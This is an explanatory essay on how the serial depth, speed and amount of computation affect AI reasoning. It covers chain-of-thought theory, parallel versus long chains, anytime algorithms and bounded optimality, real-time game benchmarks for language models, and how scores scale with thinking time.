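When a model writes a chain of thought, it reads each token back before producing the next. Each new token requires another pass through the layers, which can use the results of the previous pass, so the serial depth available to the model grows with the length of the chain.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, and each token records what the machine has just written and which way it has moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the earlier moves and finds the most recent token that records a write at that position. How much power the transformer gains depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the input.

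| Tokens written for an input of n tokens | If n = 1,000, ignoring constants | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | at most the problems in TC⁰ |
| log n | 10 | at most the problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| n | 1,000 | any task that needs a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| n² | 1,000,000 | whether a route exists in a network of one-way streets |
| any fixed power of n | depends on the power | exactly the problems in P, including circuit value |

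A very short chain of thought may add almost nothing, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no reasoning problem for which log n tokens would help. For long chains, they warn that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

The positive results in the table also assume that each part of the attention mechanism averages evenly over the tokens it selects, that no token attends to itself, and that the model uses a slightly generalised form of the usual normalisation. The precision may now grow with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the chain of thought. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a result by Li and colleagues showing that a chain of thought also lets transformers with a fixed number of layers and finite precision solve inherently serial problems. All of these theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training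 will find them.

Liu and colleagues claim more broadly that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. They call this the serial scaling hypothesis. Their case is strongest for physical simulation. Billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can carry out any computation, so predicting their positions exactly is in general as hard to parallelize as running an arbitrary program. The claim that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial is more speculative.

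They acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most cases that occur in practice, or give a good enough approximation. This concession is important because most uses of AI need neither exact answers nor answers to every possible question. They also limit the hypothesis mainly to problems in P, since for harder problems the total work becomes prohibitive before the need to do it in sequence does.

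Repeating a computation doesn't always add useful depth. A diffusion model produces images or text by refining them over many rounds, which looks serial. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network used in each round is limited to TC⁰, the whole model is too, even with infinitely many rounds.

A transformer can gain depth without writing anything by passing its internal state through the same layers several times before choosing a token. Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind whose users can choose the number of loops (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, 2025). In theory, a few loops can replace a long chain. Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that about log n loops are enough to track the cups, whereas their earlier method writes about n tokens. Each loop updates every position in the text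 at once, so it can combine the swaps in pairs.

Serial models are also awkward to run on current hardware. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) supports the serial scaling hypothesis but points out that this hardware is built for work that splits into independent parts.

### One long chain or many short ones

With a budget of 16,000 tokens, a model can write one chain of 16,000 tokens, or write eight independent chains of 2,000 and take a vote on their answers. If the eight chains run in parallel, they finish in about an eighth of the time. They also take less computation, because a transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones in its chain, and the eight short chains need only about an eighth as many comparisons in total. But each short chain has only an eighth of the serial depth of the long one, and the vote adds very little depth.

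In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which this depth matters. The prompt lists, in random order, the links of a network made of two separate pieces. The model has to say which of two targets lies in the same piece as the starting point. If each piece is a single path, the model has to follow it link by link. In the experiments, reasoning models needed a chain of thought of some minimum length to solve this version, and taking a majority vote over shorter chains didn't help.

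In a harder version, the path has a series of junctions, each with a short route, a long route and a dead end. A search that chooses at random and never turns back stays on the shortest path with probability

1 / (3 × 4^(d−1)),

where d measures the number of stages. This is 1 in 48 for three stages and 1 in 768 for five. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on different kinds of chain. At five stages, a model trained on complete searches, including the wrong turns, always found a valid route. One trained only on the direct routes that such searches end with succeeded 11% of the time, and one trained on shortest paths never did.

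The short-chain models improved with repeated sampling at about the rate expected from chance. With each further stage, the shortest-path model therefore needs four times as many samples, while a full search needs only a roughly constant number of extra tokens. When Mirtaheri and colleagues cut off the full-search model's chains at different lengths and sampled several of each, longer chains did better than a larger number of shorter ones at every total token budget.

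Qwen3, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and s1, all open models with 32 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern on a two-stage network. They needed about 1,000 tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach. Extra chains helped only once each chain was that long. Lengthening the chains eventually brought diminishing returns, and sampling more chains became the more efficient way to improve.

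Long tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones also favour a single chain of thought over parallel sampling. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma3 12B on a long series of steps over many turns. At each turn, the model either wrote a chain of thought or gave several direct answers that were put to a majority vote, using about the same number of tokens either way. Voting did worse than the chain of thought. The paper contrasts this with mathematics and common-sense reasoning, where other researchers had found parallel sampling highly competitive.

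Other experiments favour parallel chains. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports about 22% more accuracy from parallel chains than from telling a model to "wait" and think further, and about 47% more than from making it think for an exact length. However, both of these other methods make a model continue or stop when it otherwise wouldn't. The result is therefore good evidence against padding a finished chain, but weaker evidence against a chain that is long because the problem needs it.

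The difference between these tasks is largely a matter of how often one short chain succeeds. If a chain succeeds with probability p and a checker can recognise a correct answer, the probability that at least one of k independent chains succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each chain independently has a probability p = 0.3 of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one of ten chains reaches it is 97%. If p = 1/768, that chance is only 1.3%. A majority vote needs more than one correct chain, because the right answer has to be more common than any wrong one.

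Even when a problem needs serial steps, some tokens in a chain may be unnecessary because the model repeats itself or pursues a mistake. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests a method that starts several chains, stops when the first few finish, and votes among their answers. On mathematics benchmarks, voting among the first three did better than an ordinary majority vote with the same amount of thinking. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) also finds that choosing the shortest of several solutions gives better results per token than a vote.

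*Parallel-Probe* (2026) finds that when parallel and sequential thinking are combined, accuracy varies substantially with how a fixed budget is divided between the number of chains and their length. The majority answer usually stops changing long before the longest chain ends, on average about 31% of the way through, so waiting for that chain to finish often adds delay without changing the result.

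### A hundred steps in half a second

People can recognise a familiar object in about half a second, although neurons take several milliseconds to respond to a signal. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed this out in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). At five milliseconds per step, there is time for only about 100 steps in a row. This limit, called the 100-step rule, implies that the brain can't recognise objects by running a serial program of millions of steps.

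The rule limits how many steps the brain can take in sequence, but not how many operations it can do in parallel at each step. If Sejnowski's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second is right, the brain could carry out 5 × 10¹⁴ operations in that half-second, or five trillion per step. Recognition would then be an extremely wide and shallow computation, more like a single pass through a transformer than a long chain of thought. The comparison is loose, because signals in the brain can also travel in loops.

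The figure of 100 is a rough upper limit. Half a second has room for 250 steps of two milliseconds, or 50 steps of ten. Carrying signals from the eyes and to the muscles also takes some of that time. The rule covers only exchanges between neurons, so any computation inside a neuron is additional.

Longer thought isn't limited to 100 steps. An hour fits 720,000 steps of five milliseconds, and someone who writes down intermediate results can continue for months. But deliberate reasoning is much slower. A person who does long multiplication at one digit a second produces 3,600 digits in an hour, and each digit may take up to 200 neural steps. The person gains depth by using earlier results in later steps, as a model does in its chain of thought.

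The rule also doesn't show that human thinking is equally shallow in every subject, or that a machine must divide up the work as the brain does. A computation with a depth of 10⁹ would take neurons about 58 days at five milliseconds a step, however many of them took part. A processor that does a billion steps a second in sequence would finish it in one second if each level contained a single step. But if recognising an object takes 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, the same processor working alone would need almost six days to do what the brain does in half a second.

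## Deciding when the world does not wait

A single processor that needs six days to recognise a flying ball is no help in catching it, even if its answer is correct. Whether an answer arrives soon enough depends on the surroundings as well as on the amount of work, its serial depth and the computation rate. An agent that can't finish in time has to either act on what it has worked out so far or think for longer and accept the delay. Computer scientists have studied this choice in theory since the 1980s, and have recently begun to measure it with programs that play games in real time.

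### When more thinking stops paying

An anytime algorithm gives an answer whenever someone stops it, and the answer improves the longer the algorithm runs. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988. A chess program can work this way by searching two moves ahead, then three, then four, and keeping the best move from the last search it completed.

Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, recommends anytime algorithms for tasks like real-time diagnosis and repair, where computing the best possible answer is infeasible or not worthwhile. His survey mainly covers systems that combine several of these algorithms. For example, a program might have ten seconds to deal with a fault in a machine, and both its reading of the sensors and its choice of repair might improve with more time. The system then needs a way to divide the ten seconds between the two.

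The usual guide to when to stop computing is the value of computation. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) credit Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald with defining it in 1991 as the expected improvement in a decision minus a penalty for the time the computing takes. By this definition, a calculation that can't change the decision has negative value, because it takes time and improves nothing.

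Suppose that a machine does r units of work a second, that the quality of its answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−rt), and that every second of delay costs 0.1. Quality starts at 0 and approaches 1. If r is 1, it reaches 0.63 after one second, 0.86 after two, 0.95 after three and 0.98 after four. The second second adds 0.23 for a cost of 0.1, so it is worth taking. The fourth adds only 0.03 for the same cost. The net value of stopping at time t is

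1 − e^(−rt) − 0.1t,

which is highest when another instant of thought gains exactly what it costs. That happens at

t* = ln(10r) / r.

A machine with r = 1 should therefore stop after 2.30 seconds, and one with r = 10 after 0.46 seconds. The table compares these with two other ways of using the faster machine.

| Machine | Stops after | Quality | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1, best stopping time | 2.30 s | 0.90 | 0.67 |
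| r = 10, same work as the slow machine | 0.23 s | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| r = 10, same time as the slow machine | 2.30 s | almost 1 | 0.77 |
| r = 10, best stopping time | 0.46 s | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The faster machine stops sooner but does 4.6 units of work, twice as much as the slow one. Of its 0.27 advantage in net value, 0.21 comes from delivering the same answer earlier and the rest from the extra work. Another tenfold increase in speed would raise the net value only from 0.94 to 0.99. A machine with r = 0.1 or less should answer at once, because even at the start, computation adds value no faster than delay removes it.

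A machine with a fixed deadline should use all the time it has if answering early brings no benefit and a late answer is worthless. With half a second to answer, the slow machine reaches a quality of 0.39 and the fast one 0.99.

### The best program for a given machine

The thinker in the example knows in advance how quality will rise, but a real thinker has to estimate how much another second would help, and making the estimate takes time too. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, conclude from this that we shouldn't ask for the best possible thinking before each decision, because working out how best to think is often harder than the original problem. They are equally dissatisfied with programs that return the right choice but may take arbitrarily long to do so.

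They propose judging whole programs instead. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs that M can run, and V(l, M, E) the value that program l obtains when M runs it in the environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l_opt = the program l in L for which V(l, M, E) is highest.

Time enters this formula only through M, because the machine's speed determines what the program has decided by each moment. If the program hasn't decided yet, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action. Two machines with the same instructions but different speeds can therefore have different best programs.

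Russell and Subramanian also distinguish feasible functions from computable ones. A function is computable if some program eventually returns its value, and feasible on a machine if some program returns the value when it is needed. Perfect chess is computable, but they argue that no program on a standard personal computer could play it under tournament rules.

In one example, an agent has three procedures for making a decision. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline falls at a random moment within ten seconds, and the agent gets nothing if it has no answer by then. The five-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5, so it is worth 0.25 on average. The two-second procedure is worth 0.16 and the seven-second one 0.21. Running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one also gives 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

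On a machine four times faster, the procedure that took five seconds takes 1.25 seconds and is worth 0.44, but the one that took seven takes 1.75 seconds and is worth 0.58. An engineer who upgraded the machine but kept the old program would miss almost half of the available gain.

A better program can also improve results on the same machine. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, a well-chosen sequence of quick and slow reading procedures did about 7% better than the best single procedure. The sequence was also less sensitive to irregular arrivals, because it had usually produced some answer by the time an early letter came.

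An agent that doesn't know its deadline loses only a limited fraction of its computing time. Suppose a program produces good answers only if its running time is set in advance. An agent facing an unknown deadline can run it for one second, then start afresh with two, then four, then eight. If the deadline falls just before the eight-second run ends, nearly 15 seconds have passed and the agent has to use the answer from the four-second run. In general, the last completed run is at least about a quarter as long as the total time available. On a machine four times faster, the agent therefore does at least as well as one that knew the deadline and used the original machine.

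To get general results, Russell and Subramanian relax their standard and accept a program as "basically along the right lines if it just needs a faster (larger) machine". The relaxed standard ignores any constant factor in speed, as does the optimality of universal search, though they say they would not be happy with an enormous factor.

### An environment that keeps moving

In the cases so far, delay has either reduced the value of an answer or made it worthless. Often the problem also changes during the delay. A car travelling at 20 metres a second moves 10 metres in half a second, so a steering decision that takes half a second is based on a view of the road from 10 metres back.

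Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, traditionally leaves this out, because the environment pauses until the agent acts, as it does in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the pause with a fixed interval. While the agent works on state sₜ, the environment moves to sₜ₊₁ under the action aₜ that the agent chose earlier. The new action takes effect only from sₜ₊₁. The agent therefore has to take into account both the current state and the action already under way:

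- turn-based: choose aₜ from sₜ, and apply it in sₜ;
- real-time: choose aₜ₊₁ from sₜ and aₜ, and apply it in sₜ₊₁.

Ramstedt and Pal proved that a problem in which the environment does not wait for a decision is equivalent to a turn-based problem whose state includes the pending action, so existing learning methods still work in principle. In their experiments, however, Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method, did worse when the environment did not wait. They attribute this to the method having to learn from data that the pending action will happen next, which its designers already know. A version with this knowledge built in did better.

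Their agent always finishes choosing within one interval. Later researchers dropped that assumption. In the resulting real-time decision problem, the environment updates on a fixed schedule, and at each update it applies the agent's action if one is ready and a default action otherwise. If the interval is long enough for the agent to always finish, the problem is turn-based again.

How much an agent can compute between updates to its environment determines the time pressure it faces. Only this relative speed matters, so experimenters can study the effect of speed on the same hardware by limiting how many tokens a language model may write per update.

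### Language models in games that do not pause

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that keep running while the model chooses a move. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, the player eats apples that soon disappear, while avoiding obstacles and its own growing body. In Overcooked, the player prepares soup alongside a scripted partner that doesn't wait for it. If the model hasn't chosen a move by the next update, the player keeps moving as before in Freeway and Snake, and stands idle in Overcooked. The games update every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens, depending on the setting.

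The study tested two simple designs. The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which thinks with no time limit and then issues a series of moves. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning and makes a move at every update. Scores for each game run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest reward any agent obtained in that game.

At medium difficulty, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per update to 0.05 with 4,000. The reactive agent scored 0.39 at every setting because its short answers fit into even the shortest interval. In one Snake game, the planning agent correctly worked out that eating the nearest apple would lead to a collision. But the snake kept moving while the agent reasoned, and it crashed into a wall because the agent's plan was made for an earlier position.

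Wen and colleagues combined the two models in a system called AgileThinker. The planner thinks continuously in one thread. Near the end of each interval, the reactive model reads the latest state of the game and the planner's unfinished reasoning, then chooses a move. AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 over the same range. The reactive model can check whether the plan still fits the position without waiting for the planner to finish.

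Harder games hurt the reactive agent more than AgileThinker, which adds a planner. With 8,000 tokens per update, the reactive agent scored 0.89 on easy games but only 0.15 on hard ones, because it didn't look far enough ahead. AgileThinker scored 0.88 and 0.50, so the planner did not improve the score on easy games but more than tripled it on hard ones.

Part of AgileThinker's advantage could come from running two models at once, which gives it more tokens per update than either agent alone. To check this, Wen and colleagues made the two threads take turns within a single allowance of 8,000 tokens. The average score over the three games fell from 0.77 to 0.72, still far above the reactive agent's 0.39 and the planner's 0.11. Most of the benefit therefore comes from dividing the allowance well, and the best division depends on the game. The reactive model did best with about 5,000 of the 8,000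 tokens in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other two games, and badly with 500.

R1 scored only about 0.01 when it had to stop reasoning after 4,000 tokens and make a move, because a chain of reasoning that ends halfway usually contains no decision. This makes R1's reasoning a poor anytime algorithm, although the reactive model could extract something useful from the unfinished text.

### From tokens to seconds

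The experiments count tokens, which can be converted to speeds by assuming how often the game updates. If it updates every 80 seconds, a model that writes 50 tokens a second can write 4,000 tokens per update, and one that writes 400 a second can write 32,000. The table gives the scores at medium difficulty for each speed, averaged over the three games.

| Tokens a second | Tokens per update | Planning agent | AgileThinker | Reactive agent |
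|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| 400 | 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

According to these figures, running the same planner eight times faster takes it from near failure to near success, with no change to the model and no further training. Its score rises because it now finishes its plans while they still apply.

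The gain is also uneven. Doubling the speed from 50 to 100 tokens a second adds 0.06, the next doubling adds 0.66, and the last adds 0.15. A planner that needs 12,000 tokens to decide is late when it has 8,000 tokens per update and on time when it has 16,000, so a modest increase in speed can matter a lot near that point and hardly at all elsewhere. The reactive agent gains nothing from more speed because it doesn't use the extra time.

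The individual scores behind these averages are noisy. In Overcooked, the planner scored 1.00 with 16,000 tokens and 0.84 with 32,000, though more time shouldn't hurt it. Each score comes from 32 runs across eight versions of the game. But the planner's collapse is much too large to be noise, and it recurs with other models. A later DeepSeek model, V3.2, fell from an average of 0.81 to less than 0.01 on hard games, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.93 to 0.05 in Freeway. AgileThinker's advantage is less robust. With V3.2 on hard games and only 4,000 tokens per update, AgileThinker averaged 0.39, slightly less than the reactive agent alone, which averaged 0.42.

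The conversion assumes that writing time is proportional to the number of tokens. When Wen and colleagues timed DeepSeek's public service, the relationship was almost perfectly linear, at about 0.047 seconds per token, or 21 tokens a second. They also repeated the comparison in real time, with the games updating every six minutes, enough for roughly 8,000 tokens. AgileThinker scored 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked. The planner scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0.00, much as expected from the token counts.

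These games are very slow. At 21 tokens a second, the planner would take about 25 minutes to write its allowance of 32,000 tokens, and the cars in Freeway move only once in that time. For the cars to move once a second with the same allowance, the planner would need to write 32,000 tokens a second.

### Training a model against the clock

The models in those tests had learned to reason about problems that did not change while they worked. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, asked how much a model improves when it trains under time pressure. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, on Snake and on Frogger, another game about crossing traffic. Each game had three training tasks and one task reserved for the final test. In Frogger, the reserved task was to cross the road and then return to the starting square.

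The method has three parts. The model trains in games that keep moving while it reasons, so it loses reward if it takes too long. New game states appear in the middle of its reasoning, so it can revise its plan when a car moves. The time pressure also increases gradually. Training starts with 1,600 tokens per game update, and this interval shrinks by about a fifth at regular points until it reaches the target, which can be as low as 50 tokens.

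Schneider and colleagues compared this with four alternatives. The first was a model trained in games that paused until it moved. The second, AgileThinker, used that model in both of its threads. The third, S1, trained the model under a fixed cap, forcing it to choose a move whenever its reasoning reached the limit. The fourth was a reactive model that learned to move without reasoning. Time pressure hardly affected the reactive model's rewards, but they were low. The others lost the following shares of their reward when the allowance fell from 400 to 50 tokens per update.

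| Method | Loss on trained tasks | Loss on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in games that wait | at least 97% | at least 97% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| S1, with capped reasoning | 43% | 54% |
| Real-time training | 18% | 31% |

The percentages make AgileThinker look better than it was, because it had less reward to lose. Averaged over all the time pressures, it earned 18% of the possible reward on the unseen tasks, compared with 61% for S1 and 83% for real-time training. This is consistent with its success in Real-Time Reasoning Gym, where much larger models had at least 4,000 tokens per update. With a small model and a few hundred tokens, the planning thread may produce too little for the reactive thread to use.

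The models also failed for different reasons. In the unseen Frogger task, the model trained in waiting games never made a bad move, but with 50 tokens per update it lost every game because a car hit it before it had decided anything. S1 always moved in time but lost 76% of its games through faulty moves. The model with real-time training won 69%, lost 19% by acting too late and lost 12% through faulty moves. It had learned to think longer about some moves than others, whereas S1 had the same cap on thinking for every move.

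Schneider and colleagues also tested their method in Snake by adding its parts one at a time. The columns give the number of tokens per update, and the scores are shares of the possible reward.

| Version | Trained, 200 | Trained, 100 | Trained, 50 | Unseen, 200 | Unseen, 100 | Unseen, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + practice in moving games | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
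| + new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradually rising pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practice in moving games makes the largest difference, and it helps about equally at every speed. Seeing new states while reasoning helps mostly at 200 tokens, where there is still time to act on them. On the trained tasks, raising the pressure gradually helps most at 100 and 50 tokens, but on the unseen task at 50 tokens it adds only 0.03. Because each row builds on the one above, the gain from each change might depend on the order in which the changes were added.

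### Learning how long to plan

A language model's reasoning has no natural stopping point, which makes it hard to study the choice of thinking time separately. Muppidi and colleagues used programs in which that choice is explicit. Their planner, which follows the design of AlphaZero, uses a network to suggest moves almost instantly and can improve on the suggestion by simulating many possible continuations. More simulations give better moves but take longer.

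On top of this planner, they trained a small network, the gate, to choose how long to plan in each situation. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, it chooses between one and four frames of the game. While the search runs, the player keeps moving according to the planner's instant suggestions. The search takes these moves into account, so it plans for the position in which its chosen move will take effect. Using the gate adds little delay, because one pass through its network takes far less time than a search.

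Each frame gets 32 simulations on average, whichever option the gate chooses. Planning for four frames concentrates 128 simulations on one decision instead of spreading them over four. Any improvement therefore comes from using the same amount of computation at better moments.

The gate scored 10% higher than the best fixed planning time in Pac-Man (2,370 against 2,149), 11% higher in Snake, and 65% higher in Tetris (45.6 against 27.6). The best fixed time in Tetris was three frames, a good compromise for an agent that had to treat every position alike. The gate never used three frames. It reacted within one frame when the board was nearly empty and used two or four when it was crowded.

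Muppidi and colleagues summarise the pattern as deeper planning in dangerous or cramped positions. That fits Tetris and Snake but not their Pac-Man results, where the gate reacted quickly when a ghost was close and planned for longer when the ghosts were far away. The value of computation explains both cases, because a crowded Tetris board makes careful placement more valuable and a nearby ghost makes delay more dangerous.

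They also tested the gate in two board games, Hex and Go, where the position doesn't change while the player thinks, but each simulation uses some of the player's time. A player who runs out of time has to rely on the network's instant suggestions. Averaged over several clock settings, the gate's expected score was 0.58 in Hex and 0.59 in Go. The best alternatives, which included rules of thumb from existing game programs, scored 0.46 and 0.51. The gate mostly chose the shortest search when it had little time on the clock, and it chose longer searches far more often when it had more time.

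To check that the results didn't depend on simulated delays, Muppidi and colleagues ran the three video games on one graphics processor and the planner on another, at 8 to 12 frames a second. The gate worked without retraining, and its scores at nine frames a second were close to those in simulation. On the A40, the slowest of the three processor types tested, searches began to miss their deadlines at the highest frame rates. A planning schedule that suits one machine can therefore fail on a slower one, as the theory of bounded optimality implies.

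### How far training can replace speed

On the unseen Frogger task, the model with real-time training won 69% of its games with 50 tokens per update, while the model trained in games that waited for its moves won 49% with 400. Here, training more than made up for an eightfold disadvantage in speed. But the model with real-time training also did better with more time, winning 95% of its games with 400 tokens per update.

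Training can save time by removing reasoning that didn't help, by teaching the model when a quick answer is good enough, and by storing results it would otherwise have to work out. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, training is a search for a better program for the same machine. Once the agent has the best program, only a faster machine can help. Nobody knows how close these agents are to that point. Some problems also need a minimum number of steps in sequence, as with the long paths in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, and training can't fit those steps into an interval that is too short for them.

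The learned skills may also be narrow. The unseen tasks in Frogger and Snake use the same boards and nearly the same rules as the training tasks. Gradually raising the pressure requires control over the environment's speed, which Schneider and colleagues note is unavailable in the physical world. The gate's planner needs an exact simulator of its game, and it chooses from a short list of planning times that the researchers set by hand for each game.

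All of this evidence comes from small games with a few possible moves, and the studies of language models mostly measured time in tokens. Delay also does unusually little or unusually great harm in these games. A player in Wen and colleagues' version of Freeway can be hit repeatedly and still finish, whereas one collision ends a game of Frogger. Much work with language models, such as writing a program or checking a proof, happens in surroundings that barely change within an hour. An eightfold increase in speed would matter much less there than it does to the planner in the 80-second example, unless the model used the saved time to think further.

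## How much better answers get with more computation

A faster machine can take more steps before a deadline, but how much those steps improve its answer varies a great deal. Chess programs play better with every doubling of their thinking time, but each doubling helps less than the last. Language models also usually improve when they reason for longer, but on some tasks they do worse. If someone has seen only ten tosses of a coin, thinking for longer soon stops telling them anything more about it.

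### Rating points per doubling

Chess has the longest record of what extra steps are worth, because its players share a scale. On the scale that Arpad Elo designed, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 200 means 0.76.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) traces chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or 73 per doubling. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had expected 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling. The 242-point figure probably overstates the value of speed, because later programs also had better software.

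The way these programs search should produce a steady gain per doubling. Looking one ply further ahead (one move by one side) multiplies the number of positions by a roughly constant factor. In early experiments, an extra ply was worth about 200 points, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). If each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by six, a doubling is worth about 77 points.

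A cleaner test keeps the program fixed and changes only its thinking time. rebel13.nl's *Time odds matches* tested two leading programs this way, at one to 16 seconds a move. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) used 10,000 games at each doubling of thinking time to test Obscuro, which plays a form of chess where most of the opponent's pieces are hidden. The table converts Obscuro's scores into rating points.

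| Program | First doubling | Points | Last doubling | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 1 to 2 s | 55 | 8 to 16 s | 34 |
| Stockfish 14 | 1 to 2 s | 37 | 8 to 16 s | 27 |
| Obscuro | 1/16 to 1/8 s | 45 | 8 to 16 s | 16 |

If a chess program that thinks for one second per move moved to a processor eight times faster, the three doublings in speed would add 180 rating points by the Deep Blue team's rule, giving it an expected score of 0.74 against a copy on the old processor. The measured gains are smaller, at 146 points for Komodo and 87 for Stockfish, which correspond to expected scores of 0.70 and 0.62. Komodo needed sixteen times the thinking time to gain 180 points. These ratings come only from games between copies of the same program, and Stockfish's are noisy, with a gain of only 15 points from four seconds to eight.

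The gain also shrinks over a much wider range of computation. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rates 1,658 without searching and 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move, but the last tenfold increase adds only 137 points, or 41 per doubling. One reason is that no program can do better than perfect play. As both sides make fewer mistakes, more games are drawn. In games between copies of Obscuro, the share of draws rose from 9% at the shortest times to 16% at the longest.

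### Training in place of search

A program can also do its computing in advance. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. In the range between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 rating points. An agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games.

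A toy model gives the same fraction. Each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins with probability 2/3. The agreement would make sense if playing Hex amounted to picking the best of a pool of strategies, but Jones says it may be a coincidence.

Jones then varied how many positions a trained network could search before each move, from one to 512. As the search grew, the network's strength rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. With ten times as much training, a network could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position. The extra training therefore shortens the wait for a move about as much as a processor fifteen times faster would.

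This trade-off between training and search surprised Jones, who had expected an improvement to take much less computation during play than in training. His explanation is that search has to improve the choice in only one position, whereas training has to improve it in all the positions that might arise. Suppose the original training took as much computation as searching for a million moves. The extra training then takes as much as searching for another nine million and saves 14/15 of the search on each move, so it reduces total computation only after about 9.6 million moves.

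### Accuracy against the length of reasoning

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a similar curve for language models. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation spent on answering. In the same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found a trade-off like Jones's, in which a smaller model with well-allocated computation could match a much larger one on problems that the smaller model already solved some of the time.

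A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that

score = a + b × log₁₀ C,

where C is the amount of computation. Every tenfold increase in C adds b points, so going from one minute of reasoning to ten adds as much as going from ten minutes to 100. If the waiting time stays the same, a machine ten times faster also adds b points, and one twice as fast adds 0.3b. The same line looks discouraging to anyone paying for the computation, because each further gain of b points costs ten times as much as the last.

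Developers now let users choose how much a model reasons, usually through an effort setting with levels such as "low", "high" and "max". *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, cites DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1-Flash model. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increases the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, an answer grows from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. A machine 2.5 times faster could write the longer answer in the time the slower machine takes to write the shorter one.

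If those two averages lay on a straight line, b would be 23 points. Ten times more tokens would then bring the score to 99%, and 100 times more would bring it to over 120%. Since a score can't exceed 100%, it must rise more slowly at some point. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, run by ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, notes that its curves typically flatten as thinking time increases.

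Gains flatten at the top settings of recent models. Claude Opus 5 gains 87 rating points from "high" to "xhigh" on a benchmark of office-style work, but only 27 more from "xhigh" to "max", according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scores 97.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at both "high" and "max", and that its ARC-AGI-2 score rises only from 88.3% to 90.4% between those settings. The model has almost no room left to improve on ARC-AGI-1, but gains can be small even when scores are low. On the chart-reading test in *Chartography* (2026), where the best model scores 45%, moving from about 40% to 45% multiplies the cost several times.

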